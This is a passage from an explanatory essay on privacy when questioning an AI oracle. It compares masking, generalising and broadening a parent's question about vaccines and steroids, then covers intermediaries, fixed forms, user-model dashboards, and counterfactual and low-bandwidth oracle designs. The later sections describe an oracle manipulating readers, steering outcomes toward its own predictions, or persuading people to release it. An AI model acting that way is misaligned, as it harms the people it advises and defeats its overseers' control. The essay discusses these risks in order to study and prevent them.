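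| Generalised | Can a four-year-old who is taking prednisolone have routine vaccinations? | An interest in a child of that age on that drug |
| Broadened | Which childhood vaccines should wait until a course of steroids ends? | An interest in children and steroids |

The Royal Children's is a hospital in Melbourne, and "needles" is a common Australian word for injections. Masking removes the hospital's name but leaves "needles", which still points to Australia. It also removes the child's age, which the answer depends on, and keeps the mention of night shifts, which is irrelevant.

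The generalised version hides much more, though an oracle might still identify the parent if only one of its 50 questioners has a four-year-old. It also leaves out the country, which is a clue to who the parent is but also affects the right answer. Doctors often postpone live vaccines for children on high doses of steroids, but can usually give them other vaccines. American children get live vaccines against measles and chickenpox between the ages of four and six, while the routine Australian vaccination at four includes no live vaccine.

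This conflict is the main drawback of hiding information from an oracle. A prompt in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) instructs a model to keep a detail only if the question would be completely unanswerable without it. The generalised question passes that test because an oracle could answer it, but the oracle would have to cover several countries or guess which one applies. Shen and colleagues instead designed their anonymiser to keep clues that serve the writer's purpose. On one set of invented comments, its rewrites scored 0.98 for preserving meaning and left a reader's accuracy at 41%, compared with 0.85 and 33% for the method of Staab and colleagues.

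The broadened question avoids some of the conflict because it covers more than the parent needs to know. The oracle lists the vaccines that should wait, and the parent checks whether the one due next week is among them. But the parent must know which vaccine is due and apply the general rule correctly, and many people ask an oracle because they need help doing that.

### Intermediaries, pools and resets

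A person could also have someone else ask the oracle. If a company's 50 staff sent their questions to a librarian who reworded them, the oracle would see the librarian's spelling, vocabulary and sentence length, and could learn about the staff only from the content the librarian kept. But the librarian would learn what all the staff were asking, and the oracle would have more of the librarian's writing than anyone else's. If the answers also came back through the librarian, the oracle would have repeated chances to influence the librarian.

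A language model on the asker's own computer can do the same job. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that replaces sensitive details with placeholders and restores them when the answer arrives, but acknowledges that the remaining text may still reveal what kind of detail is missing. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) goes further by turning a task into mathematics and then into a different story. The second step is needed because the structure of the mathematics could still suggest the original task. A problem about sharing out scarce medicines, for example, might become one about loading vans. The local model records what stands for what so it can apply the answer to the original problem.

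This works when the answer depends on the structure of the problem. It can't help with the question about prednisolone, because that answer depends on what the drug does. Rewriting the question can also distort the answer. *PAAC* (2026) notes that restoring placeholders is mechanical, but after a full rewrite the local model has to reinterpret the reply and may lose information.

Having many people share one channel and wiping the system's memory between questions both make it harder to build up a profile, as the arithmetic on shared channels showed. But wiping the memory means the asker has to explain the situation again each time. The parent's second question would need to mention the daughter, the drug and the hospital stay again. People could therefore end up putting more about themselves into each message, which would offset some of the protection.

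### Fixed forms

If a form lets people choose only from a list of questions, everyone who picks a given question sends the same words. This completely removes each person's writing style, along with any slant or presupposition they would have added.

A form also limits how much each choice can reveal, because a choice among n questions carries at most log₂ n bits. For a form with 200 questions, that is 7.6 bits. The average is usually lower because some questions are more popular than others. If half of all requests were for the same question and the rest were spread evenly over the other 199, each would carry 4.8 bits on average. Much of that information would concern the topic and reveal nothing about the person. Claude Shannon estimated that English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so a freely typed question of 100 letters might carry about 100 bits.

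Still, 7.6 bits is more than enough to single out one of 50 staff. Ten choices could carry up to 76 bits, more than twice what it takes to single out anyone alive, but the real figure is lower because people's choices repeat and overlap. If the system records the hour of each request, that can add as many as 4.6 bits.

People using a form can ask only the questions it lists, so a form suits a power station, where engineers can list most of the likely questions in advance, much better than it suits a worried parent. Adding a box for "other details" would bring back most of the clues about the user that the form had removed.

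### Showing and editing the user model

Designers can let people see and change what a system has already inferred about them. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display that uses probes to show a chatbot's current estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users can fix any of these estimates at a value they choose, and the system then alters the chatbot's activations to match.

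The display helped people notice how the estimates affected the chatbot's answers. When one of the 19 participants asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and then set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. A woman found she got better answers when her gender was set to male. Five people said it was uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, but participants generally wanted to see it and valued being able to correct it.

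After six messages, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A display that always showed "adult, college, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were in the adult age group, and 11 were women.

Editing a user model changes what the system does with a clue but leaves the clue in the conversation. It also covers only the attributes that someone has built a probe for, so a chatbot whose estimate of the user's gender has been edited could still respond to signs of loneliness. Correcting a mistake gives the system new information, because a user who changes "male" to "female" has told it her gender. Editing also requires the cooperation of the system's operator.

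### Removing the motive or the means

Two proposals for oracles are meant to stop the system from using what it knows about its readers to manipulate them, even if it knows a great deal.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains why a system might influence people even if its only goal is to answer correctly. If its reward depends on whether a prediction comes true, it gains from making the prediction come true. For example, a respected system that forecasts a company's bankruptcy could bring about the bankruptcy by causing investors to panic.

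The counterfactual oracle removes this motive by rewarding only answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random draw usually sends the answer to the person, and the oracle gets no reward whatever happens next. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. An oracle that seeks reward should therefore answer as if nobody will read the answer, because influencing a reader earns it nothing.

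In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network learned in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit, so a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network learned to predict accurately what companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions, but its predictions remained wrong when people did see them.

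The design also works only for questions whose answers a machine can check without anyone having read the oracle's reply. For the question about vaccination, someone would have to make the decision without advice, record what happened to the child and enter the result into the scoring system. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't fit this format. The design still leaves some reason to infer things about the asker. If a company's finance director asks whether the company will survive the year, the asker's identity is evidence about the answer.

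The low-bandwidth oracle is instead limited to a fixed list of answers, and its designers leave out any that might persuade someone to release it. With a list of 32 answers, it can send only five bits at a time, so it can't write a message to suit a particular reader's fears. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the oracle must be rewarded for each answer separately. Otherwise, an oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions could combine harmless answers into a dangerous message.

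Even a short list leaves some room for influence. If the parent can receive only "go ahead", "wait" or "ask the doctor", the oracle can't appeal to the parent's anxiety, but its choice among the three still affects what happens to the child. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that a reply can also help bring about the outcome it predicts, and advise against asking questions where this is likely.

Their design can even depend on the oracle understanding its users. They suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what users want without being told, and could answer subtle questions if it were "knowledgeable about us and our future reactions".
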